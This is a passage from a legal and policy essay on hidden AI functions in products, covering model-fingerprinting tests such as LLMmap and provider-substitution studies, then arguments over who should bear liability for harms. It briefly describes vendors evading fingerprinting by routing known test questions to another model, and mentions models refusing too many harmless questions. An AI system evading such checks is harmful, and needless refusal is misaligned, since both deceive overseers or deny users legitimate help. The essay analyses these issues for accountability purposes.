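In trials on more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the family connections the test identified were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the connections that existed. The models had at most 4 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion, so these figures may not hold for large commercial products.

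The reliability of a positive result also depends on how many of the tested products contain the model. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 products for a banned model, and 50 of them contain it. A test that detects the model in 85% of those 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the others (both rates are invented) would produce about 43 correct alarms and 19 false ones. Almost a third of the flagged products would not contain the model. An agency should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to demand documents from the vendor, not as proof.

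Dario Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap, a tool that identifies the model behind an application from its answers to as few as eight carefully chosen questions. It told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy, even when applications added their own instructions. But it works best for models it already has data on, and developers now release new ones every few weeks.

In 2024, Irena Gao and colleagues looked for unannounced changes in 31 commercial services that rented out four of Meta's Llama models. They found that 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published. Those providers might have substituted another model, but they might also have quantized the original to save money or used different settings. With about ten answers to each prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. A deployer could use the same approach to check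 whether its vendor has changed models since last month, even without knowing which model the vendor used before.

A model's developer can sometimes trace it better than an outsider can. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. In 2025, Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues used this to check whether the pattern of memorization in a suspect model follows the order of the developer's training data, which a separately trained model would match only by chance. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of so strong a match by chance was about one in a hundred million or less. The test requires the order of the training data, which few companies publish, and the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to particular words, which many products do not provide.

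Tests that identify a model from its answers can fail even when the vendor isn't trying to hide it. A product that looks up documents, filters its replies and rewrites them in a house style may no longer sound like its underlying model. A product that sends one request in twenty to a second model will look almost the same as one that doesn't. Distillation also makes results ambiguous, because a strong resemblance between two models could mean that one is a modified copy of the other or that it was trained on the other's answers. A vendor that wants to deceive testers can recognise known test questions and send them to a different model.

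Hidden functions often produce no text for a tester to compare. The triage model in the hospital's records system produces a waiting list, the recruitment software produces a ranking, and the snack machine records an age and a sex. A deployer also has to suspect that a model is there before it can test it. These methods can show whose model is ranking the Denver company's applicants only after someone has noticed that the applicants are not listed in order of arrival.

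A deployer could solve the problem of access by contract, requiring its vendor to let an independent laboratory compare the model's weights with those of well-known published models. The laboratory would report only the result, so the vendor's weights would stay secret. This would work for a vendor that runs a modified open model on its own computers, and Cursor's maker could have arranged such a comparison. A vendor that rents a closed model from a large developer does not have the weights and would have to ask the developer to cooperate.

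## Who should bear the loss: arguments about incentives, information and fairness

Even after a deployer traces a hidden function to its source, it and the other firms in the supply chain may disagree about who should pay for the harm. There are serious arguments for making the deployer pay, or the firm that hid the function, or the foundation model developer, or all of them together.

Much of the argument is about who would take more care if they had to pay. As an invented example, suppose a vendor sells the same patient records system to 100 hospitals. Each hospital faces a 2% chance that a hidden function in the system will injure a patient who wins £1,000,000 in damages. The expected loss is £20,000 per hospital, or £2,000,000 in total. For £50,000, the vendor could search its whole product and question its suppliers. The search would reveal any hidden function, which the hospitals could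 then switch off. A hospital could test its own copy for £15,000, with a 50% chance of finding the function.

### The deployer should pay

The case for charging the deployer has four premises:

1. It chose the product.
2. It profits from the product, or at least saves money by using it.
3. It deals with the injured person, who may not know of any other firm in the chain.
4. It can press the vendor to do better by asking questions, demanding a warranty or buying elsewhere.

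Judges give similar reasons for non-delegable duties. Reed and colleagues take a milder position on regulated businesses such as banks. They would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would also hold firms above it in the supply chain responsible according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. They think that if any one party bears the whole burden, that party is liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

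The fourth premise is weak for small buyers. In the example, a hospital that bore the whole loss still wouldn't test its own copy, because the test would cost £15,000 and save £10,000. It also wouldn't pay the vendor £50,000 for a search to avoid a £20,000 loss. The search would be worth buying for three hospitals together, but they would have to organise themselves, and the other 97 would benefit for free.

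Many buyers can't bargain over the contract either. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports that the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, has complained about contracts that limit or exclude AI providers' responsibility.

A buyer that can neither inspect an AI product nor bargain over its terms may become a "liability sink", taking the blame for failures it could not control. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns that this could happen to British doctors. In one of its hypothetical cases, an AI system wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The GP follows the advice, and a week later the patient is in hospital with a serious bleed. The paper argues that the developer should share the liability, and asks the government to treat AI systems as products subject to strict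 liability.

Medical Protection has an interest in this reform, which would reduce claims against its members, and both its cases are hypothetical. In the other case, a radiologist reassured by an AI system misses a lung abnormality that should have prompted further tests. The radiologist also made a mistake, and the paper accepts that both the radiologist and the developer should be liable.

Hidden functions change who risks becoming the liability sink. A GP who follows a recommendation knows there is one. If software secretly reorders a waiting list, there may be no individual doctor to blame, and the claim is more likely to be against the hospital. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) criticises AI makers for using human supervisors and contract terms to shift liability onto their customers. When a function is hidden, the supposed supervisors don't know it is there to supervise.

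Supporters of deployer liability can reply that the hospital need not bear the final loss, because it can seek repayment from its vendor. That is a good answer only if the contract doesn't cap what the vendor pays.

Insurance could also give small buyers more influence. Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) favours applying product liability to AI. In a passage quoted by Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, she points out that insurers can pool information about risk from many policyholders. One insurer covering all 100 hospitals would be willing to pay for the vendor's £50,000 search.

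### The party that hid the function should pay

Courts often explain negligence with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The vendor would easily be careless under that test if it omitted the £50,000 search, which would prevent an expected loss of £2,000,000. But a court has to work out those figures afterwards, with much less information than the vendor had.

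Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed a simpler test in which the court would ask only which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", would bear the loss whether or not it had been careless. For AI, Sharkey would have courts ask whether the user or the developer was better placed to prevent the harm. A court could often answer that without explaining how the model produced a particular output.

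Telling the buyer about a hidden function is usually the cheapest precaution. A hospital that knows about a triage model can test it or switch it off. The firm that added the model can disclose it in a paragraph, while the hospital has to search for something it has no reason to suspect. Even if the vendor doesn't know what its product contains, its search costs £500 per hospital and always works, whereas a hospital's test costs £15,000 and fails half the time. On this argument, the loss should fall on the firm that could have told the hospital about the model but didn't.

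But the vendor may have known as little as its customer, as Adaria apparently did at Waterloo. It may also be bankrupt or in a country where the injured person can't realistically sue.

A vendor that didn't know about an AI function in its product can still be the right party to bear the loss, because Hirschoff and Calabresi's test depends on who could have found out at the lowest cost. The vendor has a contract with its supplier and can ask questions that a hospital using the product can't. If the supplier lies, the vendor can try to recover the loss from it. If only firms that knew about the function were liable, vendors would have a reason not to ask.

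*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it does. A court could then hold whoever controls the failed layer responsible. The register would make hidden suppliers easier to find, but it wouldn't settle cases in which each layer works on its own but the combination fails, as when the CV reader and ranking model each satisfied the four-fifths rule but broke it together.

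Damages are harder to collect from bankrupt and foreign vendors. For products from abroad, the EU's new product liability rules help by making importers liable too. Where those rules don't help, either the injured person goes uncompensated or someone else has to pay in the vendor's place. The deployer is a reasonable choice because it picked the vendor. Even a small clinic that can't inspect a vendor's code can check whether the vendor has insurance.

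### The foundation model developer should pay

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make the developer of a "frontier" model its manufacturer under product liability law. The bill's findings give three main reasons: a small number of developers control the most powerful models; only those developers have the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe; and their contracts push liability onto businesses that can do little to test the model or prevent harm.

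Supporters can add that large developers have more money than most vendors, and that one repair protects everyone. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an online discussion, explains that a maker pays once to design a product that withstands users' mistakes, while the alternative is for every user to be careful all the time. If a model reads foreign qualifications badly, its developer can correct it for every employer whose recruitment software relies on it.

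But a developer cannot foresee everything that people will do with a general-purpose model. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases and then misdiagnoses a patient. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. The range of possible uses also makes the risk hard to insure, which is a reason American courts have given for not holding the makers of sound components liable.

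Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability could make models less useful. A developer that had to pay whenever somebody misused information about drug doses might make its model refuse far too many harmless questions. People who needed the answers would lose out, and the developer would have little reason to consider their loss.

Ramakrishnan would instead keep negligence law with some changes, and rejects the view that developers should never pay for misuse. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the injured person could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts would also extend developers' duties to some financial and emotional harm, where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

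These changes would seldom help people harmed by hidden functions. If a triage model places a sick child too low on a list, the error is not outrageous, and it may have occurred because the vendor did not test the model on letters about children.

The model bill gives developers a defence if they can prove that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning doesn't count as substantial alteration. Even without this defence, the developer in Ramakrishnan's university example may not be liable, because the bill also requires the model to be defective, and a sound model that a university has trained badly may not be defective.

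Whether a developer can pay damages depends on the size of the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had taken reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence fails when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with such risks can itself be negligent. Few hidden functions in hospital or recruitment software could do damage on the scale of Ramakrishnan's example, so a large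 developer could normally pay.

For hidden functions, the more important problem is that both the model's mistakes and the lack of disclosure need correcting. The developer can fix the mistakes, but it can't tell a hospital about a triage function it doesn't know the vendor has built. Making the developer bear the loss is therefore a good way to improve models, but it does little to get functions disclosed unless the developer helped to build the product.

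### Everyone in the chain should pay

In 2014 the law professor David Vladeck proposed treating the companies behind a driverless car as a common enterprise. An injured person could then recover damages from the group without proving which company was at fault. Writers on medical AI have since discussed the same idea for hospitals, doctors and software developers.

Several firms contribute to an AI product, and the injured person usually can't tell which one failed. Hopkins and colleagues describe AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. Under common enterprise liability, the injured person doesn't have to settle that dispute before getting paid. The firms, which have the evidence, can divide the cost among themselves later. For similar reasons, *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) suggests that India could learn from American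 chain-of-distribution liability, under which an injured customer can sue the businesses that helped bring a product to market.

The Future of Life Institute's bill includes a more limited version. Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable, so a patient could collect the full damages from any of them. But the patient would have to show that the model was defective and that the conduct of the firm being sued was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm. The bill's definition of a deployer doesn't require knowledge, so it would cover a hospital unaware that its records system ran on a frontier model. The bill would not cover a single-purpose model, such as the face detector in a snack machine.

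Sharing the cost can weaken each firm's reason to be careful. Suppose the expected loss across all 100 hospitals is only £120,000, and four firms split it equally. The vendor's £50,000 search is still worth making overall, but it would save the vendor just £30,000, so the vendor won't pay for it. Firms would also raise their prices to cover one another's mistakes, and might all buy insurance against the same loss.

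Dividing the damages unequally would help with the incentives. The bill directs courts to consider each firm's part in the defect and its access to information about the model's behaviour and risks, so a vendor that kept a function secret would probably pay most of the damages. The firms would still dispute who was responsible, but among themselves and after the patient had been paid. Part of the increase in prices would cover costs that injured patients now bear, but the lawyers' fees for four defendants would be a new cost.

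Contracts could still undo the division. The bill voids any promise to indemnify a frontier developer, but it does not expressly stop an ordinary vendor from requiring a hospital to indemnify it.

### Whether liability can force disclosure

The threat of a lawsuit can make firms less willing to look for problems. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer's own tests may later help prove that its model caused the harm and that it knew the risk. A vendor that never searches its product avoids creating that evidence. To encourage disclosure, a liability rule has to make it cost firms more to ignore potential problems than to look for them.

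One rule would shift the loss to any supplier that failed to disclose the function, whether or not the supplier knew about it. Another would give deployers a safe harbour, so that if a hospital asked the right question and received a false answer, the firm that gave the answer would bear the loss. The table applies both rules to the 100 hospitals, assuming that the vendor can pay and that a written question costs a hospital £200.

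| | Hospital bears the loss | Silent supplier bears the loss | Safe harbour for a hospital that asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a hospital saves by asking | Little, since the vendor has no reason to check its answer | Nothing | £20,000 |
| What the vendor expects to lose if it doesn't search | Nothing | £2,000,000 | £20,000 for each hospital that asks |
| Who looks | Nobody | The vendor | Hospitals ask, and the vendor searches once three have asked |

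The vendor looks hardest for hidden AI functions when it is liable for failing to disclose them, because it answers to all 100 hospitals from the start. But the hospitals have no reason to ask. They may even prefer not to know, since a hospital that has received a proper disclosure becomes responsible for what it does next. Vendors would be tempted to disclose everything in a 900-page manual, so the rule would work only if it required disclosures that a hospital could be expected to notice.

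The safe harbour gives deployers more reason to check, since a hospital that spends £200 asking the vendor is protected from an expected loss of £20,000. But the vendor then has a financial reason to search only if enough hospitals ask. If only two do, it expects to lose £40,000 and won't spend £50,000 on a search. A vendor that finds a hidden function might also tell only the hospitals that asked. The clinics least likely to ask are probably the small ones most at risk of becoming liability sinks.

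The wording of the question would matter too. The University of Waterloo asked about subcontractors, but it would have had to ask what the machines could see, hear or estimate about people. A vendor that replied "not to our knowledge" should be treated as if it had not answered, because otherwise every vendor would use the phrase.

Either rule could leave the patient worse off if it barred a claim against the hospital and the vendor then went bankrupt. It would be better to let the patient collect from the hospital and use the rule only to decide how much the hospital can recover from the vendor. The two rules can also be combined. Suppose a hospital recovers all of its loss from a silent vendor if it asked, and 80% if it didn't. The vendor then has a reason to search, because it expects to lose at least £1,600,000 if it doesn't, and each hospital has a reason to ask, because a £200 question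 saves it £4,000. A small clinic that never asked still recovers most of its loss.

All of this assumes that injured patients discover what happened to them. If only one in 50 does, the vendor's expected loss under the first rule falls from £2,000,000 to £40,000, and the search no longer pays. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm they have caused. If a similar law tripled this vendor's damages, its expected loss would rise to £120,000 and it would search again. The Future of Life Institute's bill would also let a court draw conclusions against a developer that can't produce its test results and incident reports, which developers would have to keep for at least six years.

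If only one patient in 200 finds out, the vendor's expected damages are £30,000 even when tripled, so it does better by staying ignorant. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules could fully correct such incentives among frontier developers, and concludes that the law must require them to investigate their models' risks in advance and have independent outsiders check the work.
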